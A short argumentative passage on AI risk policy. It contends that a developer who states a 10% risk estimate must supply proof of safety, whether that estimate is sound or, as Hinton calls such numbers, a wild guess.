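A developer who states a 10% risk has, unlike a toaster maker, given a reason to ask for proof of safety. This holds even if, as some skeptics would argue, developers' estimates are worthless and so can't justify a limit. If the estimate is sound, the risk exceeds all the proposed limits. If it is a wild guess, as Hinton says such numbers are, the developer doesn't know how large the risk is and can't have shown that it is small enough.
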